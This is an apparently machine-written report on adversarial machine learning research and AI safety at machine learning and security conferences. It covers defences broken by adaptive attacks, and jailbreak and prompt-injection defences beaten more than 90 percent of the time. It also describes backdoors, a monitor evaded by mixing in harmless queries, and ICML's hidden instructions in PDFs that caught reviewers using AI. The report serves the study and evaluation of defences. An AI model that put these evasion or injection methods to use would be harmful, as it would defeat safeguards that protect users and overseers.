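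Many newcomers did not know the older literature. Biggio and Roli complain that a growing number of papers dated the field to 2014 and rediscovered known methods, such as training a substitute for a system the attacker can't inspect and then attacking the substitute. They found the wrong date in papers by both computer vision and computer security researchers, so having its own conferences had not kept the security community aware of its earlier work. Biggio and Roli give examples rather than a count, and their own papers were among those overlooked, but anyone can check the publication dates.

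The gap seems to have narrowed within a few years. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, cites a line of work going back to 2004. But the two discoveries had left the groups with different questions. Finding the smallest harmful change is a good way to study how unstable a network is, but a real attacker has no reason to stick to it if a slightly larger change works more reliably.

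### What each side asks of a defence

Researchers usually assume that an attacker may replace a correctly labeled image x with any image x′ whose distance from x is at most some limit ε. The attack succeeds if the program mislabels even one permitted x′. The program's true accuracy under attack is the share of test images for which it labels every permitted x′ correctly.

Nobody can try every x′, so researchers run an attack and count the images the program still classifies correctly. If a weak attack fools the program on 20 of 100 images and a stronger one fools it on 70, the measured accuracy is 80 percent in the first test and 30 percent in the second, and the true figure could be lower still. A researcher can therefore get a better score by running a weaker attack, without improving the defence.

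Security researchers deal with this by stating what the attacker knows and can do (the threat model). They then assume an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs an attack to beat it. Biggio and Roli also recommend testing programs against increasingly strong attacks, because a program that is more accurate than another on ordinary data may fail sooner under attack.

At machine learning conferences, a new method is usually expected to beat earlier methods on a shared benchmark. This works well for recognising photographs, because nobody is altering the photographs to defeat the newest method. But a fixed set of old attacks is a poor benchmark for defences, because researchers can design a defence that stops only those attacks.

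Some machine learning researchers made the same criticism. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most papers on defences studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Most of them worked at Google Brain, then a leading deep learning laboratory, so the two cultures were never completely separate.

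### Nine defences, then thirteen, then twelve

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes ICLR 2018 as "teeming with defense methods". In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine of the accepted defences, all presented as resisting an attacker with full knowledge of the system. They left out two defences with mathematical proofs and one presented as resisting only less well-informed attackers.

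Six of the nine defences failed completely and one failed partially. Athalye and colleagues tested each one within the limits that its own paper had set on the attacker. The two that did not fail both trained the program on examples of attacks. The better of these still labelled 47 percent of the images correctly under attack, and the new tests did not contradict its paper's claims.

Athalye and colleagues posted their results in February 2018, before ICLR had met. ICLR's public submissions probably helped them to work so quickly. The criticism came partly from the security community. Co-author David Wagner had co-chaired the programme of the IEEE security symposium in 2003 and 2004, according to IEEE S&P. But ICML, a mainstream machine learning conference, published the paper and gave it a best paper award, a few months after machine learning reviewers had accepted the weak defences it exposed.

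Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But they picked thirteen recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and beat all of them. Most gave no protection at all. Each defence's authors agreed that the new attack worked, except in one case where they did not reply.

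Tramèr and colleagues chose one defence for each distinct idea, so the thirteen are not a random sample, and the result does not mean that every published defence was broken. But they did not choose defences for being easy to beat, and they reported on every one they selected. Their attacks needed no new techniques. Researchers had often tested their own defences with an attack that had worked on an earlier one, without adapting the attack. This formally met the reviewers' new requirement but missed its purpose.

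By 2025 the subject had moved to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, users get a model to produce harmful material that its developers tried to block. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or email so that a model reading it acts against its user. The original papers on most of these defences reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The attacks Nasr and colleagues used succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve.

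Two of the defences, for instance, worded the model's instructions more carefully. A standard set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. The researchers also ran an online contest with over 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, conclude that testing of language model defences had become worse than testing in the field was a decade earlier. Many authors were again using fixed lists of old attacks. One reason is that the best attackers of language models were often people, who are expensive to hire, while for images a short program could find better attacks than any person. Many researchers were also new to the field and may not have known about the earlier failures.

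### Did security conferences do better?

Nobody appears to have made the obvious comparison by attacking a matched set of defences from security conferences just as hard. The closest substitute is a study of defences against backdoors, which an attacker plants in a network during training. A network with a backdoor might label images normally until one has a small logo in the corner, and then give that image whatever label the attacker chose. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, read 183 papers on such defences, nearly all from nine leading conferences, and recorded how the defences had been tested.

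| | AI conferences | Security conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on backdoor defences, 2018 to 2025 | 133 | 48 |
| Considered an adaptive attacker | About 55% | About 67% |
| Reported how often attacks succeeded | About 65% | About 80% |
| Reported accuracy on ordinary data | About 48% | About 39% |

As expected, security authors were somewhat more likely to consider an adaptive attacker, but the difference amounts to only about six of the 48 security papers. This test, which the security field regards as essential, was missing from a third of them. Security authors were also less likely to report whether the defended system still worked on ordinary data. The figures only show whether authors considered an adaptive attacker, and Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen cases show that authors can do so and still test a defence poorly.

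Some defences published at security conferences have failed. In 2016 Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and colleagues presented one called distillation at S&P. A year later, at the same conference, Carlini and Wagner presented an attack that beat it. Carlini also broke AI-Guardian, a defence published at S&P in 2023. StruQ, which appeared at USENIX Security in 2025, was one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues beat, even though Wagner, a leading critic of weak defences, had helped to design it. These are individual cases and don't show how often such defences fail.

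Security conferences also publish fewer defences, which makes the comparison harder. Of the 54 works on defences collected in *Landseer* (2026), 28 appeared at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR and seven at the four big security conferences. If security reviewers reject most defences, the few they accept might be better than average. Or researchers may prefer to send defences to machine learning conferences.

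### Hard on defences, easy on attacks

Some researchers think the suspicion has gone too far. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, counted 21 papers on attacks and four on defences among the 2023 S&P and USENIX Security papers on evasion, meaning attacks that alter the input to a finished system. We can't tell how much of this gap was due to reviewers without knowing how many papers of each kind researchers submitted. But one successful attack is enough to defeat a defence, so reviewers can always imagine that a defence will fail.

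Eykholt and colleagues argue that reviewers examine attacks much less closely than defenses. Their main example is a USENIX Security paper about a program that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who is assumed to have full access to the program. In the more modest version, the attacker also knows about 30 percent of a week's record requests, roughly 24,700, whereas a doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140. A threat model is useful only if reviewers ask whether such an attacker could exist, and the security reviewers apparently did not pursue that question.

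The complaint about defences is partly about machine learning reviewers, who by then shared the security community's suspicion. At ICLR 2020, one reviewer dismissed a defence as a clever version of a trick that Athalye and colleagues had exposed. Another reviewer asked for adaptive tests of a different defence, but its authors had already run some, and nobody answered when they asked how to design a better one. Yet the conference accepted five of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. The reviewers were right to be suspicious but could not reliably tell which defences were weak.

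Eykholt and colleagues also question whether a defence needs to work alone. In practice, a model is part of a larger system whose operators can watch for unusual behaviour. In one simulation, they combined an image classifier hardened against attack with a monitor that checked for suspiciously similar queries, and it caught a standard attack in 93 of 100 runs. An attacker who mixed in enough harmless queries could evade detection almost every time, but this took longer and required guessing how many queries the monitor stored.

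Nasr and colleagues would not call this security, since they think a defence that can be broken in a day on ordinary hardware offers no real protection. Eykholt and colleagues have the better case for systems such as the hospital's, which outsiders can't freely query. Their argument is weaker for a public chatbot, because anyone can keep trying new prompts and share the ones that work.

### SaTML: a conference for both groups

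The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) first met in Raleigh, North Carolina, in February 2023. Its first programme chairs were McDaniel and Papernot, two of the researchers behind distillation. In the first call for papers, *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Papernot (2022) said the conference would help to develop a "unified, coherent scientific community". The founders did not complain about unfair rejection, so their motive was closer to that of S&P's founders than to that of ICLR's.

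Before the conference existed, a 2020 ICLR workshop, *Towards Trustworthy ML*, had tried to bring together people from machine learning, security, privacy and fairness. Its organisers thought too much work focused on mathematically convenient problems that were hard to relate to real threats. In 2024 Papernot said that a community formed at workshops and at the two kinds of conference now had "its own home", according to a student's account of the conference's second meeting (Wyllie, 2024, *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*).

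SaTML's organisers took much of their reviewing process from security conferences. They accept systematization papers and position papers as well as new research, and the first call allowed 12 pages of text, compared with nine at NeurIPS. For the 2026 meeting in Munich, reviewers turned down some papers after about five weeks. According to IEEE's timetable, the other authors then had two weeks to discuss their papers with the reviewers and revise them. This is particularly useful for papers on defences, since authors may have time to run an attack that a sceptical reviewer suggests.

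The conference is still small. In 2024 it published 34 papers, about an eighth as many as S&P, and was not much larger than the AISec workshop. But it covers more than attacks and defences. The first two papers listed in dblp's *SaTML 2023* are about fairness, and the keynote speakers have included Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who had helped run ethics review at NeurIPS, and Moritz Hardt, a founder of the workshop that became FAccT. Researchers at Arthur, a company that sells AI monitoring tools, wrote in *Reflections on SaTML 2023* (2023) that many people from industry attended the first meeting but the biggest technology companies did not dominate it.

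SaTML does not seem to have drawn adversarial machine learning away from the older conferences, since it was still the largest topic at NDSS in 2025. SaTML's founders have also stayed in the security community. Papernot and Cristina Nita-Rotaru are the programme chairs of S&P for 2026, which gives him a say in how the oldest security conference reviews papers on machine learning. McDaniel chaired the S&P programme in 2007 and 2008, long before he helped to start SaTML.

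In 2025 the ACM also announced a journal on AI security and privacy. Eykholt and colleagues describe a problem in which reviewers suspect that a defence would fail against a better attack, but the authors have no time to find out. The journal could help with this because its editors will be able to wait for new experiments.

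## AI safety at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

AI safety researchers kept publishing at the mainstream machine learning conferences after fairness researchers had founded their own. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together accepted nine AI safety papers in 2019, while ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999 in 2026. Most of these recent papers have no visible tie to a safety organisation, which suggests that the subject has spread well beyond the people who started it. But most are on topics that machine learning reviewers already knew how to judge, and very few are about AI systems that deceive or resist the people in charge of them.

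### From reliability to existential risk

The first workshops presented safety mainly as a problem of reliability, so an author could take part without mentioning human extinction. In 2016, ICML hosted "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", on systems that have to keep working when the world differs from their training data. NeurIPS followed in 2017 with "Aligned Artificial Intelligence", and ICLR in 2019 with "Safe Machine Learning". Like the early fairness workshop, these meetings moved between conferences.

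The organisers of the 2022 NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop said that, to their knowledge, it was the first workshop at a leading machine learning conference to emphasise existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. They offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk. These explanations had to engage with existing arguments about the risk or about ways to reduce it.

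The workshop's topics were still familiar. They included making systems resistant to attack, detecting unexpected behaviour, building models that pursue hard-to-specify human values, and using machine learning to help society handle AI, for example in cyberdefence. Frickel and Gross's account of scientific movements would support this approach, because it let machine learning researchers contribute work they already understood and rewarded them for connecting it to catastrophe. The weakness of the approach is that an author can win a prize for a good page about extinction and then return to the same research.

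The number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 in 2022 to 101 in 2023 and 370 in 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the most popular AI product so far, on November 30, 2022, while NeurIPS was under way, so the dates alone don't show how much of the rise was due to the small workshop and how much to ChatGPT.

### Safety workshops in 2025 and 2026

Workshops related to safety are now common, but "safety" covers several different things. For example, Cao, Zhu and colleagues organised the *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Embodied and Safe-Assured Robotic Systems*, which was about robots and self-driving cars behaving predictably around people. Engineers can care about this problem without having a view on whether AI might take over.

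Of the 102 workshops that NeurIPS accepted for 2026, only two have "safety" in the title, one on AI agents and the other on protecting children. Others cover closely related subjects, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), the security of language models, and whether models can be trusted to grade other models. None of the titles mentions existential risk, and the only one containing "extinction" seems to be about the future of science. Titles are weak evidence of what speakers discuss, since a speaker at an interpretability workshop may well talk about catastrophe. But organisers choose titles to appeal to the host conference, and they evidently don't expect mentioning existential risk to help.

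ICML's 2026 programme included workshops on technical AI governance, mechanistic interpretability and pluralistic alignment, which concerns whose values a model should follow. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026) report that they received 247 proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and had room for 44. They made the selection themselves, without outside reviewers. They thought all of the roughly 70 proposals that passed the first round would have made great workshops, so the final choice partly reflected their "personal taste as scientists". At least 60 proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, and they could accept only a handful of these.

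A safety group that proposes a workshop on agents therefore faces the most competition on one of the subjects where it has the most to contribute. Some groups improve their chances by applying to several conferences. The workshop "Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond" held its second meeting at ICML in July 2026 and is due to hold its third at NeurIPS this month.

### AAAI opens a track for alignment

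AAAI, a general AI conference, went further than NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR by giving AI alignment a special track. It announced the track for its meeting in early 2025 and repeated it in Singapore in January 2026. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the 2026 track's three chairs, had helped to organise the Aligned Artificial Intelligence workshop nine years earlier.

The stated goal of the 2026 track was to put alignment on the same level as research on making AI more capable. In its call for papers, AAAI (2025) listed superintelligence as a topic, along with governance, interpretability and the participation of affected communities. Reviewers were to ask four things:

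- Does the paper address a problem central to making AI safe, secure and aligned with human values?
- Does it discuss earlier alignment research on the problem?
- Is its method or analysis new?
- Is the evaluation good enough to show that the approach is useful?

The first question helps unfamiliar papers. At NeurIPS, someone has to decide whether such a paper is valuable to a sub-area of AI, but on this track relevance to alignment is enough. The second question makes it harder for newcomers to present an old idea as their own. The fourth question still favours experiments, so a purely conceptual paper might do little better here than on the main track. Authors also had to choose a track carefully, because AAAI did not transfer papers between them.

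The track's published papers cover a wide range. Judging by their titles in dblp's *40th AAAI 2026*, one of the first papers listed is on making language models more aware of risk, and another is on finding interpretable parts for explainable AI. Explainable AI was a common subject at AI conferences long before alignment had a track.

NeurIPS and ICLR have included safety in their lists of topics. ICLR has grouped alignment and safety with fairness, privacy and effects on society. In recent years NeurIPS has mentioned safety as one example of the "social and economic aspects" of machine learning. Listing safety shows authors that their subject is welcome and helps organisers find suitable reviewers, but it doesn't change the criteria for judging papers.

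### Counting 55,794 papers

The most complete count of safety papers at the three conferences dates from 2026. A small team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort every paper accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025 into one of four classes, based on its title and abstract. The classes were AI safety (misalignment and the risks of advanced systems); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model classed 2,328 of the 55,794 papers (4.2 percent) as AI safety.

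| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The missing NeurIPS papers probably don't distort the 2026 share much, since the three conferences have had similar shares. The boundary between the classes is a bigger problem, because a paper on explaining a model's decisions could reasonably go under safety or explainability. Another count, which covers ten venues and compares safety with AI ethics, defines its categories differently.

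The model also classified papers from only their titles and abstracts, where authors explain why their work matters. If researchers now open an abstract with a sentence about safety that they would have left out in 2019, the count will rise even if their experiments stay the same. This could explain part of the hundredfold increase, but hardly all of it. The team published the explanation the model generated for each classification, so readers can check any paper.

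### Was the mainstream won over, or was safety redefined?

This growth may mean that machine learning researchers have come to share the concerns of AI safety researchers, or that "safety" has come to mean the kinds of work machine learning researchers were already good at.

The figures on organisations and funders support the first reading. The team searched the full text of safety papers for a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a connection to at least one of them. In 2026, about 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could obtain did, or 16 percent. The number of papers with a connection grew about thirtyfold, while the number without one grew from four to about 800. The team estimates that it missed around a tenth of the affiliations, which is too few to change this conclusion.

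Funders and training programmes have still mattered. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers. The next most frequently acknowledged funder appears in ten. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, led 48 papers, more than any other organisation on the list. Google DeepMind led 42, but its researchers wrote or co-wrote 107.

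The topics support the second reading. The model gave each safety paper a single topic out of 17, and these are the counts for ten of them:

| Topic | What researchers do | Papers, 2019 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explain what happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as people want | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models resist deliberate attacks | 298 |
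| Red-teaming | Search for ways to make a model misbehave | 286 |
| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and answers | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise AI on tasks that people find hard to check | 164 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Test whether a model could help cause serious harm | 55 |
| Scheming and deception | Study models that hide their aims | 34 |
| Control | Limit the damage from a model that may be working against its users | 9 |
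| Model organisms | Build models with a dangerous trait in order to study it | 5 |

The first four topics account for 73 percent of the papers. Adversarial robustness, the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, was well established at these conferences before most of their attendees had heard of AI safety. Companies also need alignment training and safeguards to sell a chatbot, whether or not they worry about extinction. Scheming and control, which make sense as topics only if one takes seriously the possibility that an AI system might work against people, together make up less than 2 percent.

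The small topics may be somewhat undercounted, because a paper on control that uses one model to watch another could be counted under monitoring. They are also new. Work on scheming and dangerous capabilities was almost absent in the early years, so the mainstream conferences did more than relabel their old topics.

A third explanation, that language models turned several of the safety researchers' problems into practical ones, fits better than the other two. Before 2022, researchers had few general-purpose assistants on which to test whether a system follows its user's intentions. By 2024, anyone could see a chatbot invent facts or break its rules in response to a clever prompt. Machine learning researchers took up the parts of safety they could now test, many probably without accepting the larger argument that AI could cause a catastrophe.

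The model also scored each paper on a seven-point scale for how centrally it deals with safety. If the average score fell as the number of papers rose, that would be evidence that the label is being applied more loosely.

### Safetywashing

Some safety researchers have made a sharper version of the second criticism. *Safetywashing* (2024) analysed results from dozens of models on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of properties such as honesty or resistance to attack. Many of the scores correlated highly with the models' general knowledge and reasoning, and with the computing power used to train them. A company could therefore raise its safety scores by building a bigger model and describe this as progress on safety.

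Suppose that three ordinary models score 40, 60 and 80 on a test of general ability, and 50, 70 and 90 on a safety test. A new model that scores 80 on ability and 90 on safety is safer than the first two by this measure, but no safer than its ability predicts. Another new model scores 60 on ability and 85 on safety. Its safety score is 15 points higher than its ability predicts, so its developers have found a way to improve safety other than by raising general ability. A reviewer who looks only at the safety scores will prefer the new model that scored 90.

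*Safetywashing* proposes defining AI safety in machine learning research as a set of research goals that are empirically separable from general progress in capabilities. By this definition, some of the 2,328 papers would no longer count as AI safety. The critique applies especially to conferences, because their reviewers favor benchmarks and reward improved scores.

However, a property can be important even if it correlates with capabilities across models. If more capable models give fewer dangerous medical answers, patients benefit, whatever the cause. Some useful safety methods also improve capabilities. For instance, training models on human feedback made them both more useful and less likely to produce abuse, and a strict rule of separability might exclude this method. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would probably object to such a rule too, since they want the field to include anyone who works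 to reduce harm from AI.

These replies are reasons to keep studying such properties, but they don't show that a higher score reflects a new safety technique. Authors can easily report how much safer their model is than others of equal ability, which would let reviewers judge this for themselves.

Comparing models of equal ability is not enough if the test is poor. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found technical and conceptual weaknesses. It recommends borrowing from engineering, where risk assessors map out what they can and cannot measure before estimating probabilities. On this view, safety researchers can learn from fields other than machine learning, and reviewers from machine learning alone may not notice what a benchmark lacks.

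### How often do reviewers reject a good paper?

The NeurIPS organisers have twice measured how much acceptance depends on luck. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the programme, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. They returned to the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

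The conference had grown more than fivefold by 2021, and the programme chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 462 |

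Authors withdrew the other 118 papers after seeing the reviews. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23 percent. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35 percent. Reviewing was therefore clearly better than chance, and about as consistent as in 2014 despite the growth. But a different committee would again have rejected half of the accepted papers.

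A simple model shows what this could mean for one good paper. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 submissions are good, and that any committee accepts a good paper with probability 0.6 and a weaker paper with probability 0.07. The committee will accept 180 good papers and 49 weaker ones, which is 22.9 percent of the total. The number that two independent committees both accept will be

300 × 0.6² + 700 × 0.07² ≈ 111

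and they will disagree on about 235 papers, or 23.5 percent. Both figures are close to the real ones for 2021. In this model, a good paper has a 40 percent chance of rejection at each attempt, and a 6 percent chance (0.4³) of three rejections in a row. Other assumptions fit the data too. If only a fifth of submissions are good, the chance of rejection at one attempt is about 28 percent, and if two-fifths are good it is about 47 percent.

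Suppose reviewers are less comfortable with a safety topic and accept good papers on it with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6. The chance that a good paper is rejected three times in a row rises from 6 percent to 22 percent, and many students would give up on the topic before a fourth attempt.

The experiments can't show whether this happens, because if every reviewer undervalued the same topic, both committees would reject a paper on it and the organisers would record agreement. Cortes and Lawrence defend inconsistency on the related ground that varied judgements can stop reviewers from always discriminating against a particular type of paper. An unusual safety paper may therefore do better with reviewers who disagree than with reviewers who all share mainstream tastes.

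Authors' sense of unfairness is also an unreliable guide. In 2021 the median author gave their paper about a 70 percent chance of acceptance, nearly three times the actual rate. Safety researchers who complain about rejection may be right, but so many other authors feel the same way that these complaints are weak evidence of unfair treatment.

Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores for the 2014 papers with the citations those papers received over the next seven years. Scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, but higher scores did go with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones, and that people should rely less on top conferences when judging a researcher. The 2021 results suggest that stricter selection would make outcomes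 more arbitrary. The two committees each picked more than 20 papers to highlight with talks or similar honours, but agreed on only three.

Whether a paper was flagged for ethics review also depended on luck. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

### The strain of 2025 and 2026

These conferences have grown much larger since then. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and more than twice as many in 2025. ICML submissions rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, when its 1,728 area chairs had about 14 papers each. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* (2026), one area chair describes having to handle 16 papers around a job and at weekends.

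This growth is a particular problem for a new subject. The 2025 programme chairs of NeurIPS admitted that the existing reviewers may not be qualified to judge some new topics, and that even experienced people struggle while the community around them is still forming. They had also recruited many first-time area chairs. To stop authors and reviewers from colluding, they relied less on reviewers' bids and more on automatic matching. Bidding is one of the few ways a safety specialist can ask to review a safety paper, so this measure, though sensible, may have made good matches less likely.

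Authors and reviewers have added to the strain by using AI. ICML (2026) complained of "thinly sliced contributions", in which someone submits many small variations on one theme, and said AI tools were making this worse. ICLR (2026) found submissions that cited nonexistent papers. Its organisers used software to check the references and had people review those it flagged. The chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed fabricated reference. The organisers also ran two AI-text detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which ones appeared to be entirely machine-written.

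The organisers of ICML went further and set a trap for reviewers. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe how it worked:

1. Reviewers either agreed to use no AI at all or accepted a policy that let them use it to understand papers and polish their writing.
2. The organisers hid an instruction in each submitted PDF, where a language model would read it but a person would not see it.
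3. The instruction told the model to put two particular phrases in its review. The organisers had drawn them at random from a list of 170,000, so an honest reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance.
4. People checked every review that contained the phrases.

The organisers caught 506 reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to. Of these, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own papers, and the organisers rejected all 497 papers connected with them. The trap could catch only careless reviewers, since anyone who knew about it could remove the phrases.

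*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) found a higher rate in an anonymous survey of ICML reviewers. Of the reviewers banned from using language models, 22.5 percent admitted to using one. Of those allowed limited use of AI, 36.5 percent reported at least one use that broke the rules. The true figures could be higher, because people who broke the rules may have been less willing to answer.

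However, the choice of policy made almost no difference to the results. ICML had assigned some papers and reviewers to the two policies at random. Reviewers accepted 27.0 percent of papers under the ban and 26.5 percent under the looser rules, and average scores were nearly identical. This suggests that limited help with reading and writing does little to change the outcome. It is weaker evidence about reviewers who let a model form their opinion, because both policies prohibited that. The experiment also did not measure whether AI helps or hurts papers on unusual subjects. A model trained on past papers and reviews might reproduce the preferences found in them.

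Other organisers are openly testing AI in peer review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that every main-track paper at AAAI in 2026 received one review labelled as AI-generated. These reviews gave no ratings and did not replace human reviewers. NeurIPS has run an experiment in which reviewers worked alone, with a language model, or with a model and more structured guidance.

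During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the reviewing website, and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for many of the submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organisers froze the discussions, reset all scores to their values before authors replied, and gave every paper a new area chair. Authors whose replies had persuaded a reviewer to raise a score lost the increase and had to hope that the new area chair would read the exchange. Authors with unfamiliar ideas probably depend on such replies more than most.

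Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* that small reforms will not be enough. They calculate that AI researchers at universities now publish more than 4.5 papers each per year, twice as many as a decade ago. They propose separating peer review from meetings, with one worldwide reviewing system that accepts papers all year and regional gatherings of 50 to 200 people. The founders of the Alignment Journal have also complained about the mainstream conferences, but they responded by creating a venue for a single field. Under Chen and colleagues' plan, a safety group could hold its own small meetings and still submit its papers to general reviewers.

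### Which safety work do the criteria disfavour?

The criteria favour safety papers that resemble ordinary machine learning papers, with a method, a benchmark and an improved score, over those that identify a future problem and reason about it. For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) introduced a category for highly novel ideas too large to validate in a single paper, which would suit some work on future problems. But the organisers warned that the bar for significance and originality would be high, both in this category and for negative results.

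That second warning matters because a safety researcher's most useful finding may be that a method does not work. Papers with such findings can do very well if the method is popular. For example, Athalye and colleagues' attack on published defences won a prize. A paper showing that an obscure proposal for supervising future systems failed is harder to publish.

Some work is hard to publish mainly for practical reasons. Researchers who test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon can't safely release all the details, and reviewers can't easily trust results they can't check. The count includes only three papers on biological risk. Employees of AI companies may also study models that outsiders can't use, and the companies often publish the results on their own websites within weeks.

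The low numbers for control (9), strategy and forecasting (8) and governance (26) could reflect reviewers' dislike of these subjects, but they don't prove it, because the count covers only accepted papers. Researchers may have submitted few papers on these subjects, either because they expected rejection or because they preferred to reach readers faster online. ICLR also publishes its rejected submissions, so someone could test this by having a model classify all submissions in the same way and comparing acceptance rates by topic. If control papers had about the same acceptance rate as interpretability papers, authors' choices would better explain why there are so few.

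A safety researcher with a conceptual argument can also submit to the separate tracks for position papers, but these have their own difficulties. In 2026, the organisers of the NeurIPS position track suspected that AI had written too much of the text in 123 submissions (12.7 percent). They decided to ask for evidence of substantial human involvement and to reject papers that lacked it.

### Is it worth attending?

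Publishing in the mainstream is supposed to bring safety researchers into contact with people outside their circle. Safety researchers disagree about whether they should spend a week at a conference to get that contact.

Supporters of attending argue that safety researchers miss a lot by reading only their own community's websites. One of them guessed in 2024 that the big conferences had two to three times as much relevant work on present-day AI systems, though with more irrelevant material around it. He recommended reading all the titles in a poster session, perhaps 600, and keeping about 60, then reading those abstracts to choose 12 to 20 posters to visit. A direct question can reveal in under a minute that a result depends on an unrealistic assumption. Authors will also talk about failed experiments they left out of the paper.

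Another of his arguments, about insularity, is that mainstream researchers often rediscover ideas one to five years after the safety community has discussed them, usually without citing the earlier work. Safety researchers could treat this as a useful check rather than take offence, because a conclusion is more likely to be right if people who have never read their arguments also reach it. He suggested that safety researchers turn some of their online essays into conference papers, so that others can find and cite them.

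Other safety researchers disagreed with parts of this. One said that most of the value of a conference comes from meeting people, and that much of the published work on language models is behind what AI companies already know or will not hold up. Another thought that poster sessions help newcomers but are mostly a waste of time for experienced researchers who run experiments. A third pointed out that researchers explain their papers on social media months before presenting them.

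Defenders of attending replied that a poster session takes about two hours, less than many researchers spend on social media in a week. Going to conferences only to see friends also signals high status, so people may do it more than they should. Both sides could be right about different people. A student gets practice in judging research and meets possible supervisors, while a senior employee of an AI company has probably seen better results at work. Recruitment mostly concerns newcomers, so the sceptics' objections apply less to attending in order to recruit.

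Safety researchers have also held their own social events at the conferences. In *ML Safety Social*, Tamirisa and Bharathi announced one for ICLR in 2025, with a half-hour panel followed by questions, drinks and conversation. They expected at least 150 people, since similar events at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024 had drawn 150 to 300. These figures are the organisers' own, but they suggest that a one-evening event could draw more people than all of UAI did in 1993, at very little cost.

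Nobody seems to have recorded how many of the guests were new to safety, or what they did afterwards. The growth in papers from outside the safety organisations is better evidence of recruitment, but it is a count of papers rather than people. Measuring recruitment properly would require checking how many of the people who wrote the 999 papers from 2026 had previously published on something else.

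This year's NeurIPS may make chance meetings harder. It opens in Sydney on December 6, and satellite meetings begin in Atlanta and Paris three days later, according to NeurIPS. The workshop on the safety and security of agents is in Sydney, the one on language model security is in Paris, and the one on whether to trust AI judges is in Atlanta. A researcher interested in all three subjects will have to choose one location.

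## Conferences and a journal founded for AI safety

Safety papers that reason about future AI systems fit the criteria at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR poorly. Since 2024, some researchers who write such papers have founded a small conference and then a journal. Other organisers have set up broader meetings where safety researchers can talk with ethicists, lawyers and officials. Only two of the four venues below are archival, and one of those had not published a paper by late October 2026.

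| Venue | What it is for | Are its papers archival? |
|---|---|---|
| IASEAI conference | Research and policy on safe and ethical AI | In effect yes, since 2026 |
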